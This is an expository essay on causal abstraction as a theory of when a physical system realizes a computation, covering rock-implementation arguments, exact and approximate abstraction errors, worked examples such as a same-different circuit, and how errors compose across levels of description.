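# Approximate causal abstraction and whether a computation can be realized by degrees

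## What does it mean for a physical system to realize a computation?

A computation is an abstract procedure made up of states or variables and rules for how they change. A physical system, such as a laptop, a brain or an artificial neural network, realizes (or implements) a computation when it carries out that procedure. Many cognitive scientists assume that brains do this, and that reasoning or perception is often best described by the procedure rather than the underlying chemistry. Researchers who study artificial neural networks make the same assumption when they report that a network has learned a particular algorithm.

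Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a physical system realizes a computation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, trace it to work of the past decade. Its central condition is that an intervention on part of the system must have the effects that the computation predicts. Real systems tend to meet this condition only approximately, and much of the work on causal abstraction is about how to interpret an approximate fit.

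### Why a mapping alone is too cheap

On the obvious account, a physical system realizes a computation whenever its states can be paired with the computational states so that the physical states follow one another in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost anything meets this condition, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument step by step.

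A rock can be described so that it goes through the same sequence of states as a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so its exact total state never repeats. We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute stretches and define physical state *a* as any state the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and *b* as any state it passes through in the other three. The rock then goes through *abababa*, just as the machine goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any machine with finitely many states and no input. If having a mind means realizing the right computation, the rock has a mind. John Searle made a similar point about the wall of a room, which on a suitable interpretation would be running the WordStar word processor.

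Chalmers replied that the mapping covers only the transitions that actually occurred. A machine's rules also determine what it would do in states it never visits on a given run. Nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules, and a slightly different breeze would have prevented even the transitions that did occur. Chalmers therefore requires a reliable physical transition for every rule of the machine.

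Chalmers himself shows that this stricter condition is still too weak. Any system with a clock (a part that steps reliably through a fixed sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) satisfies it for every machine without input. The condition is nearly as weak for machines with input. A device that always outputs zero, and that also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, counts as realizing a machine that tests each number for primality and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

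Chalmers responded by changing the kind of computation at issue. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a list of separate components. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must influence one another as the rules prescribe. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) estimates how demanding this is. With 1,000 components of ten values each, there are at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints on the transitions, and the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies them all is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This overstates the difficulty a little, since someone who wants to find a computation in a wall chooses the mapping rather than drawing it at random. But Chalmers still seems right that requiring causal structure among parts rules out the wall.

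### Causal models, interventions and alignments

Chalmers's short answer was that the system's causal structure must mirror the computation's formal structure. Causal abstraction defines "mirror" precisely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explicitly proposes this as an account of implementation, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller mathematics.

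A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. If the rules contain no loops, the inputs determine all the other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule and leaving the other rules unchanged. Interventions distinguish causes from signs. For example, a barometer's needle can indicate rain, but turning it by hand does not bring rain. Run(M, i) denotes the values that all the variables of model M take under intervention i.

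A claim that a physical system realizes a computation involves two causal models. The low-level model, L, describes the system in terms of parts such as neurons, transistors or network units. The high-level model, H, describes the computation. An alignment, τ, maps states of L to states of H. Usually it maps many low-level states to the same high-level state, just as many slightly different voltages all count as a "1". Some low-level states may map to nothing, but every high-level state must have at least one low-level counterpart. A second map, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H.

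H is an exact abstraction of L when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Intervening in the physical system, letting it run, and translating the result into the computation's terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the computation. Feeding in an input is itself an intervention, so this requirement covers ordinary behaviour as well as behaviour under tampering. Putnam's argument that a rock realizes a computation did not require a match under tampering.

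Researchers usually call this relation an "exact transformation". Lorenz and Tull show that several rival notions of abstraction are versions of this consistency equation, and they report that there is no consensus on which notion suits which situation.

The equation by itself leaves the alignment very free. A constructive abstraction ties it down by giving each high-level variable X its own group of low-level variables, G(X), with no overlap between groups. A local map, πₓ, reads the value of X off that group and nothing else. For any low-level state v,

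value of X in τ(v) = πₓ(v restricted to G(X)).

H is a constructive abstraction of L when the exact-abstraction equation holds for an alignment of this kind, with interventions that set whole groups at a time. Low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored. The groups resemble Chalmers's separate regions, but the members of a group need not be next to each other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such alignment can be broken into three steps: ignore some variables, merge the rest into groups, then merge values that make no difference.

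### Three gates and a thirteen-variable network

In one psychology test, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both are mismatched. Two diamonds and two smiling faces count as alike because the objects in each pair match. A diamond with a square and a smile with a frown also count as alike because the objects in each pair differ. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons so far have not. A natural guess is that those who succeed compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

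Geiger, Harding and Icard write that guess as a circuit, which serves here as H. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three identical gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B₁ compares A₁ with A₂, B₂ compares A₃ with A₄, and C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

The low-level model L is a small neural network with hand-picked weights. Its units are ReLUs ("rectified linear units"), which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four inputs x₁ to x₄ feed a first hidden layer:

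- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first layer feeds a second:

- k₁ = max(0, (h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)) and k₂ = max(0, (h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂))
- k₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂) and k₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). (The 2025 paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.)

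The alignment maps the gates onto the network, even though no unit is a same-or-different gate and the units hold real numbers rather than bits. Each Aᵢ corresponds to xᵢ. B₁ corresponds to the group {h₁, h₂} and has value 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. B₂ corresponds to {h₃, h₄} in the same way. C corresponds to y and has value 1 when y is zero or less. The units in the second hidden layer belong to no group.

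Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), so the first pair matches and the second does not, and we intervene to make B₁ register "different". We do this in the circuit by setting B₁ to 0, and in the network by setting (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0), the values those units take when the first pair is (1, 0).

| | Circuit: B₁, B₂, C | Network: h₁ to h₄ | Network: k₁ to k₄ | y | y read as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
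| No tampering | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B₁ set to "different" | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first pair still matches, but both systems now answer as if it did not. Each judges that the two pairs are alike, which is the right answer given the tampering, even though it is false of the actual objects.

One matching case isn't enough to establish the abstraction, but the others are quick to check. Everything after the first hidden layer depends on that layer only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. A sum of 0 encodes "same" for its pair, and a sum of 1 encodes "different". Across the four possible combinations, y is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ. C therefore has the correct value in all four cases, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

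Suppose someone forces h₁ and h₂ both to 1. The units are equal, so the rule for reading B₁ would give "same", but their sum is 2, and the rest of the network treats the pair as different. No input produces this pattern, and the alignment excludes it by counting only patterns that some input produces as values of B₁. The match is therefore exact only over the permitted interventions, and someone has to decide which interventions to permit.

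Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a computer to check the larger network, which has three shapes instead of two values. All 81 possible inputs match, as do all 531,441 interventions that fix both intermediate comparisons at values taken from other inputs.

### "No Computation without Abstraction"

A trained network is unlikely to be this tidy, because training tends to spread each piece of information across many units, with the pieces overlapping, so separate groups of units may not exist. In a network trained on the same task, a search found no direct constructive abstraction. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new variable combined several units, revealed the three-gate structure.

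Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore first allow a translation of the system L. A translation redescribes the states of L one to one in new variables, so no information is lost. Under their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", L implements a computation H only if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L.

This is first offered as a necessary condition, and an example shows why one might not also call it sufficient. In a second circuit, D₁ compares the first pair but its output goes nowhere, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. A new variable, defined as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. It can therefore play the part of B₂, and D₁ can play B₁. Under that translation, the three-gate circuit is an exact abstraction of this one. But "setting B₁ to 1" now means fixing D₁ at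 1 and also rewiring D₂ so that it compares only A₃ with A₄. This changes the mechanism itself, and it is odd to say that the original circuit was already comparing the second pair.

Later in the same paper they lean towards treating the condition as sufficient too. They argue that any such alignment, however contrived, gives us a way to control the system in terms of the computation's variables, one at a time, and they think a causal explanation should provide this. They grant that the second circuit still does not look like an implementation, but they attribute this unease to our also wanting explanations to give good predictions about new inputs.

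The claim that causal abstraction is necessary for realizing a computation seems much safer than the claim that it is sufficient. If any translation between the network's states and the algorithm's is allowed, almost any network that performs a task can be mapped onto almost any algorithm for it. This is a more sophisticated version of the objection that, under a permissive enough mapping, even a rock implements every computation.

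### Two systems, one computation

The same definitions clarify multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different kinds of system can realize the same mental or computational kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Putnam's 1967 argument that pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state, because creatures as different as humans and octopuses seem able to feel it, and silicon androids or slime-filled Martians possibly could. Philosophers still dispute multiple realizability. Under these definitions, two different systems realize the same computation when H is an exact abstraction of both, each under its own alignment. For example, three logic gates soldered to a board realize the same computation as the thirteen-variable network above.

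Exact abstraction is a demanding standard, though. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe constructive abstraction and its relatives as "all-or-nothing notions", meaning that the equation holds for every permitted intervention or the relation is absent. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, which doesn't guarantee a match under every possible intervention on its internal states. An exact match is even harder to achieve for brains, because neurons respond a little differently from one occasion to the next and experimenters can set only a few of them at will. A model of how a child compares pairs of shapes will therefore almost certainly fail somewhere. Even the hand-built network fails if its alignment has to cover the pattern in which h₁ and h₂ are both 1. It would still match the circuit under every intervention that avoids such patterns, but by the exact standard neither it nor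 Searle's wall would realize the circuit.

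## How is the distance between a system and a computation defined?

An abstraction error measures how far the effects of interventions on a physical system, translated into the computation's terms, differ from what the computation predicts. If the error is small, we could say that the system comes close to realizing the computation without matching it everywhere. But there are several ways to calculate the error, and the same system can be nearly perfect on one and as bad as possible on another.

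### Two routes from an intervention to a high-level state

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the definition that much later work builds on. Its running example is El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model L has two very large variables: W, the wind speeds at points on a grid over the ocean, and T, the sea surface temperatures on that grid. Temperature depends on wind and on unmeasured outside factors. The high-level model H has only C, a coarse description of the wind, and E, a coarse description of the temperatures. One value of E corresponds to what people commonly call an El Niño. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) built H from climate measurements, and its predictions were informative but not exact.

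A setting of the outside factors is a context. The definition then goes as follows.

1. Choose a metric d on the states of H. A metric gives the distance between any two states. The distance is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state is never shorter.
2. Pick a permitted intervention i on L and a context u. Run L, and translate the resulting state upwards with the alignment τ.
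3. Translate the intervention upwards with ω, and the context with a third map, κ. Then run H.
4. Measure the distance between the two high-level states. This is the gap for i and u.
5. Find the largest gap over all permitted interventions and all contexts, and choose κ so that this largest gap is as small as possible.

In symbols, with Run now depending on the context as well as the intervention,

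error(L, H) = min over κ of max over i and u of d( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, κ(u), ω(i)) ).

Suppose, with invented figures, that E is the average temperature deviation in one region of the Pacific. We impose a wind pattern in L, which determines what would happen even though nobody can rearrange the real winds. L produces a full temperature map, which τ turns into a deviation of 1.8°C. H receives only the coarse category that the wind pattern belongs to and predicts 1.5°C, so the gap is 0.3°C. If the largest gap across all wind patterns and contexts is 0.7°C, the abstraction error is 0.7°C.

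An error of zero means that H is an exact abstraction of L, so this definition extends the all-or-nothing notion and doesn't replace it.

The choice of κ, which matches contexts, can greatly affect the distance. Beckers and colleagues allow whichever matching gives the best fit, because in their view the matching "does not play a major role". But suppose a wire's output copies a hidden switch and a NOT gate's output reverses one. If we match "on" for the wire with "off" for the gate, and vice versa, every output agrees and the error is zero. This is a small-scale version of Putnam's problem. It goes away if we treat the switch as a variable that we can set, because an alignment chosen beforehand then determines which positions correspond.

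Older measures compare the diagrams of two causal models. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connecting arrow differs between the models. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs (X, Y) for which setting X has a different effect on Y. Both require the two models to have the same variables, which L and H almost never do. Beckers and colleagues note that the second measure records whether two effects differ but not by how much, and that it covers only interventions on one variable at a time. Some pairs of models behave differently only when several variables are set together.

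### Averages, thresholds and ways of intervening

A worst-case distance can depend on a single very unlikely context. If we know how probable each context is, we can use less strict measures, and the same paper defines three.

The expected error is the largest average gap under any intervention, where the average weights each context by its probability. For this measure, κ must also map the probabilities of the low-level contexts to those of the high-level contexts. This limits the trick with the wire, because if the switch in each device is on 90% of the time, κ can no longer match "on" with "off".

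The threshold error is the probability that the gap is at least some amount β, again for the intervention where this probability is highest. It suits someone who can tolerate a forecast that is off by a tenth of a degree but not by two degrees.

Both of these measures still take the worst low-level intervention, but an abstraction is often useful because it lets us ignore strange low-level cases. For example, a room could be set to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. No real heater does this, and a heater with a fan will spread the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which gives, for each high-level intervention, the probability of each low-level way to carry it out. The third measure averages the gap over contexts and these low-level interventions, then takes the worst high-level intervention.

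The worst-case error and the weighted error can differ greatly. Suppose we extend the hand-built network's alignment so that (1, 1), the pattern it excluded for h₁ and h₂, also counts as "same". We can then set B₁ to "same" in two ways. The network always agrees with the circuit if we use (0, 0), but always gives the opposite answer if we use (1, 1), provided that the units for the second pair keep values that some input produces. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the worst-case error is 1. But if (1, 1) is used one time in a hundred, the weighted error for setting B₁ to "same" is 0.01.

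Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, make the same information part of the alignment and call it an "intervention kernel". Their example is total cholesterol, which combines low-density and high-density lipoprotein. The same change in the total can come from different changes in the two components. If doctors change the total only through a few diets that affect the components in similar ways, a model that contains just the total may have a small error. If any diet is allowed, the error can be much larger. The error therefore depends on how people intervene as well as on L and H, so the same pair of models can have different errors in different clinics.

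### Three choices behind every error figure

Geiger and colleagues put these measures into one general scheme in *Causal Abstraction*. A researcher who wants a figure for approximate fit has to choose:

- a similarity measure, Sim, which compares two states of H (it can be a distance, where low is good, or a score, where high is good);
- a probability distribution, P, over the interventions that ω covers;
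- a summary statistic, S, such as the mean or the maximum.

The figure is then the statistic S of

Sim( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) ),

with the intervention i drawn from P. The scheme is for deterministic models, and it leaves out contexts because inputs are themselves interventions. Unlike the expected error above, it allows an average over the interventions too. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the score most common in work on neural networks, is the special case where Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean.

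Their worked example is an adder. L adds any two whole numbers, H adds only multiples of 10, and the alignment rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 12 and 25, L gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and H adds 10 and 20 to get 30 as well. For 17 and 25, L gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but H still gives 30. H is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, the mean error is 4.5.

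The error is 0 in 55% of additions and 10 in the other 45%, so no single addition is off by the mean of 4.5. The median error is 0, the largest is 10, and the probability of an error of at least 5 is 0.45. All four measures are correct, but someone who saw only one of them could seriously misunderstand how H fails.

The choice of distribution matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. Suppose we set both pairs of units in the hand-built network, (h₁, h₂) and (h₃, h₄), and allow each pair all four patterns of 0s and 1s, which gives 16 interventions. The network disagrees with the circuit on the six in which exactly one of the pairs is (1, 1), so with equal weights the mean error is 6/16, or 0.375. If we keep the network, the circuit and the way of reading the units the same, but put weight only on patterns that some input produces, the mean error is 0.

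### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a system matches H on 999 of 1,000 equally likely interventions and mismatches it completely on the other one. If a complete mismatch counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1 and the average error is 0.001.

| System | Worst-case error | Average error | Probability of an error of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 1 on one intervention in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
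| Wrong by 0.001 on every intervention | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Wrong by 1 on every second intervention | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If distance is defined by the worst case, the first system is as far from the computation as the third, which is no better than a coin toss. The first system is only as far away as the second, which is never seriously wrong, if distance is defined by the average.

The worst case is useful to someone who needs a guarantee. If H predicts that a certain intervention will shut a machine down, an engineer may need to know that there are no exceptions. The average is useful to someone who will make many interventions of the kind that P describes and wants to know how much error to expect per intervention. The threshold figure is useful to someone who wants to know how often something will go badly wrong. None of these measures shows which interventions fail or whether the failures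 have anything in common.

The average also depends on the assumption that the interventions are equally likely. If an experimenter makes the one bad intervention half the time, the first system's average error rises from 0.001 to 0.5, even though the system hasn't changed.

The average is also easier to establish than the worst case. A random sample of interventions gives a fair estimate of the average but can easily miss the worst case. If one intervention in 1,000 is bad, a hundred random tests (with repeats allowed) have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a thousand miss it more than a third of the time. Establishing the worst case for a large system therefore requires an exhaustive check or a proof, and neither is realistic for a brain.

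If the average distance is zero, the two models match on every intervention that has a positive probability. If every permitted intervention has a positive probability, H is then an exact abstraction, and the choice of statistic matters only when the fit is imperfect.

### Who chooses the metric?

Every figure so far depends on a distance between high-level states, and the researcher picks it. Beckers and colleagues accept this. They imagine a model with five variables, among them gender and height, in which the distance between two states is the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences. A researcher who doesn't care about mistakes over gender can give it a weight of zero, and another who doesn't care about height can do the same for height. They call the choice "application-dependent" and leave it open. (A weight of zero has a price. Two different states can then be at distance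 zero, which a metric does not allow, and an error of zero no longer guarantees an exact abstraction.)

Rischel and Weichwald object to putting a metric on the states of H for two reasons. First, we must already have settled on H and decided how important each of its variables is, which is an odd requirement when we are still comparing candidates for H. Second, they argue that we don't need a metric if we know what the model is for, because we can directly test how good its recommendations are for that task. Without knowing its purpose, we have no basis for choosing a metric.

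Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure from information theory that compares two probability distributions. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution an outcome is drawn from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much information, in bits, the outcome gives about the toss. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common, and the distance is its square root. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance between H's prediction and the translated result from L, over all interventions on any set of high-level variables. They chose this distance partly because it gives a bound on the total error when one abstraction follows another.

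They also describe a game that gives the number a practical meaning. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B which one. A then tosses a coin to decide whether to carry out the intervention on the real system and measure the result, or to draw a result from the model's prediction. B sees the result and states a probability p that it is real. B scores 1 + log₂ p if it is real, and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it is not. (The paper prints minus signs before the logarithms, which would reward wrong answers.) A player who always says 50% scores zero. The best average score B can achieve for a given intervention equals the divergence. The error then reflects how well an ideal observer could distinguish the model's predictions from real results, without anyone having to specify how bad it is to confuse one state with another.

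This works well when outcomes are uncertain, but less well for deterministic systems, such as an ordinary neural network with fixed weights. In such a system, each intervention has one outcome and H makes one prediction. The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ at all, because an observer could then tell them apart every time. This is also a metric on outcomes, but it treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. If a model predicts 20°C, its error is the same whether the room reaches 21°C or 80°C. Rischel and Weichwald allow for other distances. They note that the approach of Beckers and colleagues corresponds to a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. That distance needs a metric on the outcomes.

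The objection about unsettled variables seems weak when the question is whether a system realizes a particular computation, because the computation is then given in advance. For example, a psychologist who asks whether a child compares pairs the way the three-gate circuit does has already chosen H.

The objection about purposes is harder to meet. Whether a system realizes a computation is not supposed to depend on what anyone wants to use the model for, so the application can't determine the metric. If the values of H are symbols such as "same" and "different", counting each mismatch as 1 is a reasonable default. If they are quantities such as a temperature or a degree of confidence, there is no obvious default, and an error figure is meaningful only if the metric is stated with it. Even the unit matters, since the adder's mean error of 4.5 becomes 0.45 if we count in tens.

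### A perfect score for a one-state model

Choosing an abstraction by its error alone can also favor a model that carries no information. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives the example of a detailed model of lung cancer, with variables such as smoking and tar deposits, and two simpler models considered as abstractions of it. In the first, smoking affects a general health index, and the error is about 0.385. The second has a single variable with only one possible value, so that value is always correct and the error is 0.

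Exact abstraction has the same feature. Every system, even a rock, exactly realizes a computation with only one state. This is harmless in itself, because realizing that computation is trivial. It becomes a problem when a researcher compares the errors of several candidates for H, or uses an algorithm to search for the H with the smallest error.

For the adder, the error is 0 both when H adds every whole number, which is full detail, and when H has a single state, which is no detail. Between these extremes, rounding to tens gives a mean error of 4.5, and rounding to hundreds gives 49.5. A low error may therefore mean either that H describes much of the adder's behavior correctly or that it specifies very little about it.

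The same three researchers had suggested a remedy a year earlier. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, propose to minimise

error + λ × information loss,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. To calculate the information loss, they take H's ordinary predictions, without any intervention, and try to reconstruct L's from them. Where several low-level states correspond to one high-level state, they divide its probability equally among them. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon distance between this reconstruction and the distribution that L actually gives.

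Their small example has three yes-or-no variables: stress from the environment, smoking and lung cancer. In L, making someone smoke gives a 62% chance of cancer, and preventing them from smoking gives a 12% chance. One candidate for H leaves out stress and keeps these two percentages. Its error is 0 because everything it includes is correct, but its information loss is about 0.44 because it omits stress. Another candidate has the same variables as the first but gives 70% and 20%. Its error is about 0.077 because it gets the effect of smoking wrong. The maximum possible error is about 0.83 because they use natural logarithms.

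The 2023 paper extends this to four measures. Each starts from an intervention on L or H and compares the outcomes in the terms of L or H. The measure that starts from L and compares in the terms of H is the kind of error discussed so far. If the comparison is also in the terms of L, the measure shows how much is lost when someone replaces part of a detailed model with a simple one and then needs the detailed results back. The other two start from H, and suit a researcher who wants to check a simple model against a more detailed one or to use the detailed one in its place. Zennaro and colleagues use the largest error over the interventions they assess, but mention the mean and a weighted average as alternatives.

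For questions about realization, information loss should probably not count as a defect, because any useful abstraction discards information. The three-gate circuit records only whether h₁ and h₂ are equal, not which of them is active, and that is why it is a good description of what the network does. The loss is more useful as context for interpreting the error. An error of 0.05 is a strong result for a model with a thousand distinct states but may not be for a model with two, and a reader given only the error can't tell which case applies.

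### Recent definitions and changed environments

Researchers have not settled on one measure. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) take the largest error over all choices of which high-level variables to intervene on and which to observe. They need an error measure because their definition of an abstraction allows any mapping that reaches every high-level variable and value, whether or not the two models agree about anything. They also separate observational error from interventional error. A model in which a barometer's needle causes rain could have zero observational error, since the needle's position is correlated with rain, and still have a large interventional error.

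By contrast, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, average the distance over both interventions and contexts. They want to learn H from measurements of L, and an average suits a learning algorithm. They prove that the upper bound on this average error shrinks in proportion as the algorithm's objective improves, provided that small changes in the learned rules' inputs never cause disproportionately large changes in their outputs. The theorem does not bound the worst-case error, so the learned H could still fail completely on a rare intervention.

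Averaging over contexts also assumes that their probabilities will stay the same. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, drop this assumption. They call the probability distribution over contexts an environment, and point out that most earlier methods learn an abstraction for a single fixed environment. An earlier and much stricter notion, uniform abstraction, requires a match in every possible environment, which no finite amount of data could establish. They instead consider all environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the one they observed, average the error over interventions in each, and take the largest average. A distance of zero includes only the observed environment, and as the distance grows, the requirement approaches uniform abstraction.

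They then learned alignments that keep this error small, and tested them on data with added noise. In simulations with linear causal relations, an alignment learned for one environment did slightly better than the robust one on clean data, but much worse as the noise increased. In a simulation of lung cancer with non-linear relations, the robust alignment did better even on clean data. Results on more realistic data were uneven. For measurements from battery manufacturing, with every sample noisy, the average error was 297 with the robust method and 320 with the same approach without robustness, but both figures varied by about 150 or more between runs, so the difference means little. For coloured images of handwritten digits, the error was 215 with robustness and 22,201 without it, and the best rival method had 471. These errors are squared distances in each dataset's own units, so comparing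 the 297 for batteries with the 215 for digits does not show which abstraction is closer to its system.

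## Does closeness at one level guarantee closeness at another?

An abstraction error compares two models, but claims about brains and machines often involve a longer chain. A silicon system may copy a neural model, the neural model approximates a brain, and the brain approximates a cognitive model, which is a high-level proposal about the computation behind some mental ability. Researchers usually check one link at a time. Whether close links make the silicon system close to the cognitive model depends on where in the chain the approximation happens and on how we measure distance.

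Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) built the lower part of such a chain in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. It begins with a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which records about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. An existing model merges the synapses that join the same two neurons, leaving about 15 million connections, and replaces each neuron with a simple unit that fires when its voltage rises above 7 millivolts. Wang and colleagues moved this model from one simulator to another and then onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Running it on the chips required further approximations, including limited-precision arithmetic, discrete time steps, and rounded and capped connection strengths. Even a small error from these approximations can change whether a unit fires, for example by moving its voltage from 6.99 to 7.01 millivolts.

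### Approximating above and approximating below

Beckers and colleagues prove two results about combining an exact abstraction with an approximation. In the first, H is an exact abstraction of L, and H′ has the same variables as H but slightly different rules, so that its predictions are always within α of H's. Then H′ is an approximate abstraction of L with an error of at most α. This is because the translated result from L always equals H's prediction, so comparing H′ with L is the same as comparing H′ with H.

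The second result puts the approximation at the bottom. H is again an exact abstraction of L, but the system we actually have is L′, which has the same variables as L and always ends up within α of it. The error of H as an abstraction of L′ is then at most k × α, where

k = max over i and u of d_H( τ(Run(L′, u, i)), τ(Run(L, u, i)) ) / d_L( Run(L′, u, i), Run(L, u, i) ).

The numerator is the distance between the two systems after translation, in H's metric, and the denominator is the distance between them before translation, in L's metric. So k is the most that the alignment stretches any difference between the two systems. The two metrics need not be related, so k can be any size.

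Suppose that a high-level variable is 1 when a unit's activity is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under some intervention the unit's activity is 0.49 in L and 0.51 in L′. The activities differ by 0.02, but the high-level values differ by 1, so k is 1/0.02, or 50. If the systems never differ by more than 0.02, then α is 0.02 and the bound is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which equals the actual error. A more accurate copy may make such errors rarer, but it doesn't make them smaller. With activities of 0.495 and 0.505, α falls to 0.01, but k rises to 100 and the error is still 1.

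The bound can also be much too high, because the largest difference and the largest stretch may come from different interventions. If another intervention gives activities of 0.1 and 0.3, α becomes 0.2 and the bound becomes 10, even though the variable's error can never exceed 1.

Since k covers only states that the two systems reach, engineers can keep it small by keeping their devices away from the threshold. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated transistor circuit that adds two bits. The paper's alignment treats a voltage between −0.5 and 0.5 as 0 and a voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 as 1, and assigns no value to other voltages. Changing a bit therefore takes a change of more than 4 volts, and for a single wire k is below 0.25 per volt. A copy that stays within those ranges, and within 1 volt of the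 original, has an error below 0.25. A bit can only be right or wrong, so the copy must have every bit right. This protection depends on the voltages staying in range. The researchers also test the circuit with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1.5 volts, which would push a wire meant to sit at 0 volts out of its range about three times in four, and they count that version as an invalid case.

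The fly model has no empty band around 7 millivolts, so k depends heavily on what H describes. If H has a variable for each spike, a tiny difference in voltage can change that variable completely, but if H records only how often a neuron fires in a second, one extra or missing spike hardly matters. Wang and colleagues judged their simulations by average firing rates in an experiment that stimulates about 20 sugar-sensing neurons. This was reasonable because the stimulation is random and exact spike times differ from run to run even within one simulator. But a match in firing rates would be poor evidence for a cognitive model in which a decision depends on which of two neurons fires first.

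### Two air conditioners

Long chains have a further problem, which can arise even without a threshold. Rischel and Weichwald illustrate it with a room that has two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, the probability of temperature n is proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100;
- 1/n³ if only the first is set to 100;
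- 1/100ⁿ if the first is on any other setting.

The first simplification removes the second air conditioner's influence on the temperature and otherwise stays as close to the full model as possible. The second simplification also removes the first air conditioner's influence. The test is to set both air conditioners to 100 and compare the predicted temperatures.

Rischel and Weichwald first use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from a reference distribution. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the reference's probability divided by the model's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the reference's probabilities. The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. If errors at most added up, the divergence between the full model and the second simplification would be no more than 0.61, but it is 1.52.

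The reason is visible in the probabilities that follow from their formulas:

| With both set to 100 | Full model | First simplification | Second simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1% |
| Temperature of 5 or more | 13% | 2% | 0.02% |

The second simplification makes temperatures of 5 or more about a hundred times rarer than the first does. This adds little to the second step's divergence, because the reference there is the first simplification, which gives those temperatures a weight of only 2%. When the full model is the reference, the weight is 13% and the mismatch is even larger. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps with arbitrarily small divergences can combine into an arbitrarily large one, so checking each simplification only against the one before it can miss a large divergence from the full model.

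Under their own measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. With this measure, the combined error of any two steps is at most the sum of their separate errors, which here is 0.42.

### What makes errors add up

Let N be a model between L and H, such as a neural model between a brain and a cognitive model. The guarantee of Rischel and Weichwald is that

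error(L, H) ≤ error(L, N) + error(N, H).

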